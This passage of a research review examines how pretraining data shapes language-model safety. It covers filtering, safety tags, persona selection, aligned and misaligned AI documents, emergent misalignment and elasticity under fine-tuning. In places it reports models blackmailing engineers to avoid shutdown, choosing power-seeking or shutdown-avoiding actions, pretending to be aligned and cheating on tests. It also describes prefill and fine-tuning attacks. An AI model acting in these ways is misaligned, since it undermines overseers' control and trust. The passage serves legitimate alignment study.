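| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
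| … plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| … plus refusals | 25.1% |
| … plus moral education | 20.0% |
| … plus harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

The well-known fall from 38.8% to 8.4% therefore measures how well safety training survives harmless fine-tuning. Safety pretraining also made a difference before post-training, when the ordinary base model completed 44% of harmful passages and the safety-pretrained one 11%.

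The reduction at each step in the table depends on the order of the steps, so the table doesn't show the separate effect of each kind of text. For instance, the refusals and the moral education came from the same harmful documents, and whichever was added second would probably lower the rate less. Maini and colleagues say moral education brought the largest gain, but in their figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, the least of the four additions. The tags lowered it the most, by 11.6 points.

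They also argue that tags have to be introduced during pretraining, because a model given them only in fine-tuning still had an attack success rate of about 30%. But this model had ordinary pretraining, while the one that reached 8% seems to have been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral education as well as the tags. The other material probably accounts for some of the difference.

The finding that filtering alone made the model less safe, which has attracted attention, rests on a difference of 5 points. Two single runs could easily differ by that much by chance if they vary as much as Chang and colleagues' did. The fall from 43.8% to 8.4% is unlikely to be due to chance.

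The average score on nine general benchmarks barely changed, from 42.8% with ordinary text to 42.9% with refusals and moral education included. The effect on over-refusal is less clear. The paper's introduction mentions that over-refusal made the model modestly less helpful, but the test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found no such loss. If a model refuses about 10% of harmless requests, a test of this size can reliably detect only changes of about 5 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a modest loss.

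### Safety judgements inside documents

SafeLM places its tags at random positions, so a tag can appear before or after the harmful words it refers to. Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method in *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), instead splits documents into segments of up to about 100 words and puts a safety judgement after each one. A small classifier labels each segment as safe or unsafe, and gives the type of harm if it is unsafe. An end-of-document marker follows each unsafe label, so the model learns to stop writing once it has judged its own text unsafe. The supervised fine-tuning examples use the same format, but each reply also starts with a judgement of the user's request.

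They designed this method because they doubt that a completely safe corpus would produce a safe model. To demonstrate the problem, they built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which only one kind of statement counts as harmful: naming a drug that will cause a given injury. A statement that a particular drug causes heart failure is acceptable, since a patient may need to know about side effects. Models with 135 million parameters trained on text from this world, with the harmful statements treated in different ways. The attacks were to write the first words of the model's reply for it, or to fine-tune it on harmless data:

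| Treatment | Success when attackers begin the reply | Success after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Rewrite harmful statements as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | not given here |
| Remove every mention of a harmful effect | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |
| Remove harmful statements and add safety judgements | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

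After the harmful statements were removed, the model could still infer them by reversing acceptable ones. This kind of inference might defeat filters for dangerous knowledge in more capable models. The artificial world makes it unusually easy, though, because every harmful statement is the reverse of an acceptable one, and the model is trained on the same reversal for harmless effects.

The team also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with safety judgements included throughout training. It resisted attacks better than SafeLM, but the two models also differed in their training data and post-training, so it is more informative to compare it with a model that was given safety judgements only in post-training. When classifying replies, the model with judgements throughout training caught 91% of unsafe ones, compared with 80% for the other model.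 It also wrongly flagged more safe replies, about five for every 100 unsafe replies in the test, compared with about two.

Judgements learned in pretraining also lasted longer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmful answers. Li, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison at sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and at every size the model with judgements in pretraining was harder to attack through its prompts. Among models with judgements only in post-training, larger ones were much better at classification, so the benefit of including judgements in pretraining may be smaller in larger models.

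The protection against fine-tuning depends on the developer controlling the model. In the main tests, the developer mixed about 30 of its own safety examples into the attacker's data and made every reply begin with a safety judgement. The attack success rate was then 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without these two measures, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. Someone who downloads an open model can skip both measures, so the method gives open models little protection against deliberate tampering.

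### A separate channel for control

In all these methods, the labels sit in the same stream of tokens as everything else. This gives whoever writes the prompt some influence over them. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express the problem with a formula. Let f be a property of the text, such as whether it comes from Wikipedia or Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer f from the context:

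p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

A few sentences in the style of Reddit raise the probability that the text is from Reddit, so the model continues in that style. An attacker who writes the start of a harmful reply exploits the same mechanism. If f is given to the model separately from the context, the second factor drops out and the context can no longer change f.

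Castillo and colleagues built such a route into MANCELLE, a family of models with 400 million and 3 billion parameters. They first ran the pretraining text through an existing model and described each segment using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of separate features. After discarding poor features and merging similar ones, they had 844 units for the larger model, each with a plain-language description.

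During pretraining, one network reads a list of which features are present in or absent from the next segment of text. A second network predicts that segment and can use the first network's output, but the text it reads or writes can't change that output. Splicing documents so that earlier text was less useful for prediction made the model rely more on the features. Developers can decide after training which features to encourage or suppress, whereas conditional training used two labels that they had to choose in advance.

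The 3-billion-parameter model followed such controls more strongly than comparable open models followed prompts or activation steering, even when an attacker optimised prompts to counteract the controls. The 400-million-parameter version also beat an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same recipe. This second comparison is better evidence that the separate channel caused the improvement.

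These tests measure how firmly the model follows a chosen direction. To use this for safety, a developer must know which features to suppress, and the current method of translating instructions into features is imprecise. For concepts outside its training set, the features it chose from a one-sentence description had a similarity of 0.41 to the ideal ones, where 1 is a perfect match. When nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from its context, so the prompt regains some of its influence. Anyone who downloads the model can also set the features to encourage harm.

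### Does a model need to represent harm to avoid it?

Maini and colleagues suggest that the model trained only on the safest documents did badly because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so could not learn to respond to them. Li, Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about toxicity. If they are right, removing harmful text from pretraining data makes post-training less effective.

Some of the evidence fits this idea. Toxicity filters made models worse at recognising toxicity, and models that had seen more 4chan represented toxicity more clearly and responded better to steering. But Korbak and colleagues' filtered models wrote less toxic text than ordinary ones, even in response to adversarial prompts, so a model can avoid toxic language partly because it has seen little of it. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model is a stronger counterexample, since it learned to refuse medical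 questions better than the unfiltered one. In the dose experiment, detection kept improving past the dose at which steered toxicity began to rise, so a better representation is not enough to keep toxicity low.

A narrower and more plausible claim is that examples of harm may be necessary when harmless and harmful requests use the same words, as with "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" Post-training needs some signal that separates the two kinds of request. Unfamiliar words can provide it when a filter cleanly removes a whole subject, but not in cases like these.

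A simpler explanation is that the safer models just had more and better safety lessons. SafeLM's pretraining text included many dialogues in which an assistant refuses a user's request, much like post-training data. Ordinary models got far fewer such examples, as did the models in Li, Tang and colleagues' comparison that were given safety judgements only in post-training. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train four models, one for each combination of including or omitting raw harmful text and including or omitting lessons such as refusals and moral education. The total number of tokens and the post-training would stay the same. If exposure to harmful text matters, it should make the finished assistant safer even without the lessons. If the lessons matter, they should work equally well in a corpus with no raw harmful text. A fifth model could receive the same lessons only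 during post-training, to show whether they need to be in the pretraining corpus.

The 4chan result lacks a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of harmless, informal forum text. If preference optimisation worked equally well on that model, conversational style or the extra training would explain the improvement better than exposure to toxicity.

Researchers could also fit a probe for harm on minimal pairs of requests, as Wu and Wei did, then remove the probe's direction from the activations of two assistants, one trained with harmful text and one without. If the first assistant is safer because it represents harm more clearly, its advantage should shrink or disappear. If the advantage remains, the result is harder to interpret, because the assistant may represent harm in several directions, of which only one was removed.

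## Does text about AI systems change how a model behaves as one?

Web corpora include text about AI systems, such as science fiction about murderous computers, news stories about chatbots, and research papers on how a future model might deceive its developers. Post-training teaches the model to answer as an AI assistant, so these descriptions could affect its behaviour more directly than insults or accounts of crimes do.

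### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that if much of the corpus consists of predictions that powerful AI systems will lie, seek power and resist shutdown, a model may learn that AIs behave this way. It may then act accordingly when a prompt gives it the role of an AI. For example, a paper on evading monitoring may teach a model how to do it, and under this hypothesis, it would also make the model more inclined to try.

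In the discussion of Turner's essay, one participant noted that fine-tuning experiments had already produced similar evidence. The open question was whether the effect would stay strong when such text was scattered through a pretraining corpus. Turner called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Readers told the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, that publishing it might help cause the misalignment it warned of. The forecasters replied in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that they were not very concerned.

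### How a description could become behaviour

One proposed mechanism is out-of-context learning, in which a model applies something it read in training even though the prompt doesn't mention it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. In a later experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents saying that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations. The model then added these annotations when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

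Marks and colleagues at Anthropic place such results in a broader account, the persona selection model. To predict stories, speeches and forum threads, a base model has to learn what many people and characters want and how they act. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Because the Assistant is an AI, the model draws on the AI characters in its pretraining data. For example, when researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that its goal was making paperclips. Its post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

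In its strictest form, this account treats each post-training example as evidence about the character:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | character)

The first factor on the right comes from pretraining. It corresponds to what Tice and colleagues call the alignment prior, the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a given character. The second factor is the probability that such a character would give the reply. Marks and colleagues think this strict form is probably too strong, but it explains several otherwise puzzling results.

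The best-known example is emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. One explanation is that programmers who hide flaws in other people's code are more likely than most to be malicious, so the examples make a malicious Assistant more probable. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code no longer suggests malice, and the broad misbehaviour does not appear. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters.

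*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides further evidence that these characters come from pretraining. It extracts directions for personality traits from the activations of partly trained base models, and finds that directions from early in pretraining can still steer the finished assistant. This shows that the assistant can still express these traits, but not how often it would do so without steering.

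In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants fine-tuned only on third-person stories about humans took on traits of the characters they resembled. Text about AI may therefore be only part of the text that shapes an assistant's disposition.

Post-training may also change more than the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task. In one version, heads meant answering a question about dice and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas its base model typically gave the two outcomes of such tosses about equal probability. The model's preferences as an assistant affected the result even though it was writing the user's words. If behaviour depends partly on something other than the Assistant's character,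 improving the AI characters in the corpus will give developers only partial control over that behaviour.

### Four corpora with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained the first model on the ordinary corpus. For the second, they removed most text about AI and repeated other documents to replace it. They trained the other two on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

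The filter removed any document containing certain terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also removed documents that mentioned an intelligent machine or similar entity together with a negative word such as "manipulates" or "dangerous". The team designed it to catch all 230 hand-labelled examples of conflict between humans and other intelligent beings, so it also removed much harmless text. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data.

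The synthetic documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. Each one showed an AI in a situation like one in the test questions, choosing the aligned or the misaligned action and explaining why it avoided the other. They made up about 1% of the tokens, or 5 billion in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. Writing a billion tokens of these documents cost about $500, while training one model cost about $35,000.

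The models then answered the two-choice questions from the earlier section on measurement. The misaligned action in each was tempting because it would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for instance by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The questions that the synthetic documents covered came from articles and podcasts, and the held-out ones came from a textbook. The table gives the share of misaligned choices by the base models, and how far each corpus shifted the log-odds of such a choice from the ordinary model's:

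| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Shift in log-odds | Held-out questions | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | – | 40% | – |
| AI text removed | 31% | −0.6 | 22% | −0.9 |
| Misaligned AI text added | 51% | +0.2 | 40% | 0.0 |
| Aligned AI text added | 9% | −2.1 | 6% | −2.3 |

### Removing text and adding it

A shift of −2.1 means that the odds of a misaligned choice fell to about an eighth of what they were. Removing AI text cut the odds to a little over half, and adding misaligned text raised them by about a quarter. In log-odds, aligned documents making up 1% of the tokens had about three and a half times the effect of removing the AI text, which was more than 9% of the corpus. These shifts come from the average rates, and averaging the log-odds of individual questions could give different results.

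Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data contained almost no accounts of an AI in a high-stakes situation, so the model had no example of good conduct to follow. The aligned documents often showed an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it. Such accounts seem to be rare in ordinary web text. Accounts of dangerous AI are common there, which may be why adding another 1% of misaligned text changed so little.

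However, the filter removed neutral text as well as bad examples, and technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among its most frequent triggers. The 31% figure is therefore the effect of removing nearly all discussion of AI, so the comparison isn't between removing bad examples and adding good ones. A narrower filter that removed only accounts of misaligned AI might have had a smaller or larger effect.

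The team also combined the two approaches by adding aligned documents to the filtered corpus. Misaligned choices fell to 4%, compared with 9% when aligned documents were added to the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues call this a marginal gain, which it is in percentage points. In log-odds, however, the filter reduced misaligned choices by 0.8 when combined with aligned documents and by 0.6 on its own, so it was at least as effective in combination. On the held-out questions, it was about half as effective in combination as on its own. The advantage largely disappeared after post-training, which is a better reason for developers to skip the filter than the small gain in percentage points.

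If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, as the earlier calculation assumed, the filter's 14-point reduction is more than three standard errors. The 6-point rise from misaligned text is too small to establish an effect by itself, and it did not appear on the held-out questions. Adding misaligned text later in training gives better evidence that it does harm.

### Late insertion and post-training

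For a second set of models, Tice and colleagues started from the ordinary model's pretraining checkpoint and added about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth as many as before. For some models they spread these tokens through midtraining, and for others they added them afterwards in an extra phase of a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. All the models then had the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference optimisation on more than 250,000 pairs of replies. The table shows misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. In the last column, the prompt also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

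| Text about AI | When added | Base model | After post-training | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | – | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| AI text removed | – | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned text added | Throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned text added | Midtraining | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned text added | Extra phase | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Aligned text added | Throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
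| Aligned text added | Midtraining | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned text added | Extra phase | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Adding documents late changed the base models more than spreading ten times as many throughout training. The models given documents late had the same pretraining as the ordinary model, so differences between pretraining runs can't explain their results. Misaligned documents in this extra phase raised misaligned choices on the held-out questions too, from 40% to 68%. Text about misbehaving AI can therefore increase a base model's misaligned choices, at least when it is added near the end of training.

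Post-training narrowed the differences between models. The shift from aligned text added throughout fell from −2.1 to −1.3, and the model trained on that text became slightly more misaligned, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to post-training safety examples that covered toxic language and dangerous requests, but not deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. Minder and colleagues, whose post-training matched the voice of their pretraining comments, found instead that most of the benefit appeared only after post-training.

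Surprisingly, the model that read misaligned text throughout training chose the misaligned action less often after post-training than the ordinary model did (27% of the time, compared with 35%). This may be because a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour is easier to correct, which is the explanation Li, Chen and colleagues gave for 4chan posts. But the models that read misaligned text late in training remained worse than the ordinary model after the same post-training. Exposure to bad examples is evidently not enough, though more of them over a longer period might be.

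The advantage could also be due to chance. The model trained on misaligned text throughout is the only one of the three misaligned models with its own pretraining run. Its 8-point advantage is just under two standard errors on the earlier assumption, and rises to 13 points, or about three standard errors, with the description in the prompt. Its misalignment also fell substantially early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain this fall. Repeating the run would show whether the advantage persists.

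### How far the effect extends

Adding aligned documents lowered average scores on general-ability benchmarks by 4 points, or by 2 points when the team added them late in training. The documents' content may not be the cause, because the model trained on misaligned documents throughout dropped by 3 points and lost even more on everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues point out that their web corpus had been tuned for several of these benchmarks, so any added text could lower the scores. Changes in the order of the data may also have contributed.

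The effect on character seems fairly narrow. On a personality test, aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for psychopathy and for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. They made little difference to five broader traits, such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences between models. The stories about kindly AI characters worked less well than the targeted documents. They included 5,219 rewritten works of public-domain fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Most of the text in such stories is about plot, scenery and other characters, which may partly explain the weaker result.

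They also fine-tuned the finished assistants on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models mostly stayed as misaligned as they were after post-training. This is reassuring about the risk that harmless fine-tuning accidentally makes a model more misaligned. It does not show that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove, because the ordinary model's score was stable too.

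None of the four corpora consistently protected models against deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They then asked open-ended questions on other subjects and had GPT-4o judge whether the replies were coherent and misaligned. Every model showed emergent misalignment. For example, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained on aligned documents answered a question about ruling the world by recommending absolute censorship.

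The formula for selecting characters suggests why the protection failed. Suppose the aligned documents reduce the odds of a malicious character relative to a well-meaning one by a factor of eight, and a malicious character is twice as likely to give each piece of bad advice. Three independent examples of bad advice would restore the original odds, since 2³ = 8, and fine-tuning sets contain far more than three. Real training does not follow the formula exactly, but a large amount of contrary evidence would probably outweigh a modest change in the prior.

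### What the questions can't settle

The documents closely resemble the questions, and choosing between two stated actions is much simpler than working unsupervised. Tice and colleagues chose to train several small models rather than one capable enough for realistic tasks. They also checked the questions with GPT-5.2, which chose misaligned actions less than 1% of the time as a helpful assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI, so a strong model can tell which action is misaligned.

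A model can also score low on this test without aligned documents. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant, which had far more pretraining data but none of these documents, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time. The best model trained on the ordinary corpus with aligned documents throughout chose it 13% of the time. The experiment shows that such documents can change a model's choices when everything else stays the same, but not that a developer with a strong training recipe needs them.

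A deeper objection is that a story about a well-behaved AI fits two characters equally well. The AI may be sincere, or it may be pretending until it has a chance to act. If both would behave the same way in the story, the story doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose a pretender would reveal itself in a fraction q of such stories. If each story counts as independent evidence about the same kind of character, n stories of good behaviour multiply the odds of pretence by

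(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1%, 10,000 stories would make pretence about 22,000 times less likely relative to sincerity. The stories would make no difference if q is 0, as it would be for an AI that waits beyond the end of every story.

The synthetic documents partly answer this, because they give the AI's reasons as well as its actions. Some of the test questions the documents cover also describe an AI that suspects it is being tested or has reasoning its developers cannot see. But a two-choice test can't show whether the model learned an aligned character or one that pretends to be aligned, because both would choose the aligned action. Tice and colleagues hope that starting post-training with a better prior will make a model less likely to acquire a bad goal early on and then hide it, but they leave this for future experiments.

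### A partial replication at OpenAI

The closest thing to a replication is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers started with a model that had finished standard pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems. They left out safety training so that it couldn't mask or amplify the effect of the documents.

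On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked as expected: the one trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. Compared with the original experiment, the differences were smaller and all three versions chose the aligned action much more often. The differences were even smaller on the held-out questions.

The kind of document made no consistent difference on seven tests of conversation, which covered matters such as deception and compliance with OpenAI's rules. The version trained on aligned documents did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, but the version trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version with no extra documents on all seven tests. The three versions' average scores did not differ significantly on tests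 of the model as an agent, which included programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating.

This counts against the simple view that a model copies the conduct described in its training documents, at least in situations unlike those described. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment failures more salient, so that reinforcement learning corrects them more efficiently. That would also fit the surprising improvement in the model trained on misaligned text throughout training. The documents may instead have made the models better at recognising a test, which OpenAI did not rule out. The experiment was also narrower than the original because it added the documents only after pretraining. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

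### Teaching a model its specification

Other researchers have trained models on documents about the particular assistant they want, rather than about AI systems in general. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on synthetic documents discussing its specification, a document that sets out how the developer's assistant should behave. This training comes after pretraining but before fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour, and is meant to control what the model learns from those examples.

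*Model Spec Midtraining* uses conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable products or for American ones. One model is first trained on documents that explain the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explain them by loyalty to America. After identical fine-tuning on the conversations, each model applies the value described in its documents beyond cheese. In terms of the persona selection model, the documents changed which character best explained the same examples.

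Li, Wichers and colleagues also report that their method substantially reduced agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own takes harmful actions to pursue a goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses the same problem as a case study in how safety training generalises. In earlier tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had also found agentic misalignment in its Claude 4 models while still training them.

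The benefit for agents seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but Li, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned their models on aligned behaviour after training them on the documents, whereas OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. Documents about AI may work mainly by affecting what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour. If so, they would do little without those examples. Researchers could test this by training models on either general stories about aligned AI or documents about their own specification, and then training half of each group on the same examples of aligned behaviour.

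## When must the data be seen for its effect to last?

A company that wants a language model for a specialised subject usually takes a finished general model and fine-tunes it on documents about that subject. Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tested whether the documents help more if the model also trains on them during pretraining. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using either general text alone or general text mixed with a specialised collection of symbolic music notation, mathematical proofs or chemistry. Each collection had about 300 million tokens. It made up between 0.1% and 5% of the pretraining tokens, and at 5% the model saw all of it about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the collection being tested until the loss on held-out text stopped falling.

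| Collection | Reduction in final loss from early exposure | Reduction in pretraining needed for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

Achieving these small reductions in loss without early exposure would take a lot more computation. For music, a model with early exposure needed about 114 billion tokens of pretraining to do as well as an ordinary model did with 200 billion. For proofs, the small model with early exposure beat a model three times its size. Models with early exposure also lost less of their general knowledge during fine-tuning.

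Baek and colleagues think early exposure works by limiting overfitting. During fine-tuning, the model trains on the collection alone, and its loss on held-out text starts to rise after about five passes. During pretraining, the surrounding general text delays this rise, as it did in Sedova and colleagues' experiments, and the model can repeat the collection dozens of times without overfitting. Adding 10% or 20% general text to the fine-tuning data slowed overfitting but did not close the gap with early exposure.

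Early exposure helped more when the rest of the corpus contained little similar text. In a test with English-to-Japanese translation, seeing translated sentences early lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the other text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. Accounts of an AI behaving well in difficult situations are probably rare in web text too, so they would be good candidates for early inclusion.

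However, when the researchers had only 30 million tokens of music, adding them during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than mixing them in from the start. Excess repetition can't fully explain the difference, because the late version made about seven passes over the music, and so did one of the mixtures they tried from the start, which was 0.1% music.

They also fitted a formula that predicts when a mixture will start to overfit. After T tokens of pretraining, the loss on held-out specialised text is approximately

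L = A · T^b + C + G · T^g

The first term falls as the model learns because the exponent b is negative, while the last term, the gap between training loss and held-out loss, keeps growing because the exponent g is positive. Every constant except A depends on the collection's share of the mixture. A fit to mixtures with up to 5% music correctly forecast that a mixture with 10% music would start to overfit at about 70 billion tokens. None of the safety experiments on timing has produced a forecast like this.

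### The pull of the pretraining data

Late training could also be a poor time to teach safety, because later changes to the model might undo the most recent lessons first. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this happens because of elasticity, a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining when someone fine-tunes it further.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, so a low loss and good compression are the same thing. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it does best overall by favouring the largest dataset. Now suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small alignment dataset D₂, and someone adds a very small amount of other text. Its fit to both datasets gets worse, in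 inverse proportion to their sizes:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much further the model's predictions have moved from it. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the soft spring stretches much more than the stiff one. Olmo 3 was trained on about 6.1 trillion tokens before post-training and about 45 billion during it, a ratio of roughly 135. If the formula held exactly, a disturbance would move the model about 135 times further from its post-training data than from its pretraining data.

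They tested two consequences of this idea. The first, resistance, is that a model should be easier to move back towards its pretrained state than away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama models on a dataset split into three equal parts, saving a checkpoint after each. They trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones (forwards), and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is fairly weak evidence, because the two directions use different answers, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may simply be easier to predict.

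The other consequence is rebound, which means that a model with more alignment training should deteriorate faster when someone reverses that training. The team fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same thing happened when the team trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was also faster in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in checkpoints with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

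Rebound is worrying for developers, but it doesn't obviously follow from the formula, in which a larger alignment dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring that should move less. The experiment also can't separate a return to pretrained behaviour from ordinary learning, because the models were trained on unsafe replies. Fine-tuning on neutral text would be a better test of whether models drift back without being trained on unsafe examples. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not follow elasticity through full pretraining and alignment.

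*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this idea. It repeats the prediction that the much larger pretraining corpus will dominate, and adds that the fine-tuning examples most likely to trigger a return are those that differ most from what the aligned model would have written.

The theory of elasticity doesn't include timing, although it is often taken as an argument for putting safety text into pretraining. It treats all the datasets as if the model compressed them together, so a billion tokens of safety text should have the same effect at the beginning of training as at the end. According to the theory, a developer who wants safety lessons to last should provide more of them or choose a pretraining corpus that conflicts with them less. Ji and colleagues mention cleaning the pretraining data as an effective but expensive option. To find out whether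 timing matters, researchers have to vary when the model sees the safety text.

### Starting safety text at different points

Sam and colleagues varied when safety text was introduced in pretraining, using models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety text consisted of the rewritten documents, refusal dialogues and harmfulness tags that Maini and colleagues had developed for SafeLM. One model trained on a mixture that included this text from the start. Two others began with only documents rated safe and switched to the mixture after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth trained only on the safe documents.

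Immediately after pretraining, the models that started at 20% or 60% completed the fewest harmful passages under ordinary decoding, which samples each token from the model's most probable options. The model trained only on safe documents completed the most. The pattern was similar after post-training. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language and facts first, and that safety text introduced too early may teach it shallow rules.

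Tag-guided decoding, in which the software uses the harmfulness tags to discard risky continuations, gave different results. Under this method, starting from the beginning gave the safest models before post-training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. The method depends on how accurately the model predicts the tags, and a model that has seen them for longer has had more practice at predicting them. But when the researchers searched for strings of characters that would make each model comply, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the most robust under tag-guided decoding. Under ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted this attack.

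The best starting point for a model that will later go through harmless fine-tuning is less clear. Fine-tuning on mathematics produced the largest differences between models. For that case, under ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues give the best starting point as 0% or 20% in one place, about 20% in another, and 20% to 60% in a third. All three include 20%, but the differences between neighbouring starting points may be no larger than the variation between training runs, which this experiment did not measure.

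Linear probes ranked the models in yet another order. The earlier the safety text began, the better a probe on the last layer could separate safe documents from unsafe ones. The effect was slight without the tags and larger with them, because training a model to predict harmfulness tags should encourage it to represent harm. The model that saw safety text from the start therefore had the clearest representation of harm, but it was not the safest under ordinary decoding.

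Starting early had no obvious downside. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 37.2% for the model that started at 0%, 36.7% for the one that started at 20%, 35.6% for the one that started at 60%, and 36.1% for the one that never received safety text. Under ordinary decoding, the models that started at 0% or 20% also complied with harmless requests slightly more often.

A later start also meant less safety text, because each model continued with the mixture until the end of pretraining. The three models trained on it for 600 billion, 480 billion and 240 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues reasonably reply that more safety text did not consistently make models safer, so quantity can't be the only cause. But the experiment still doesn't compare early safety text with late safety text, because all three models received it at the end and differed in how much they had received before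 that. The results suggest that safety text in the first fifth of training is unnecessary under ordinary decoding, but they don't show what would happen if the safety text came first and then stopped.

### Values from the first token

The experiment by Minder and colleagues controls the amount of text more closely. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and the use of power. A language model then read part of a pretraining document and wrote a short first-person comment on it, as an assistant with these values would. These comments, called reflections, averaged 53 tokens, cited relevant articles and followed a special marker. The rest of the document could not draw on the reflection, so the main text was unchanged.

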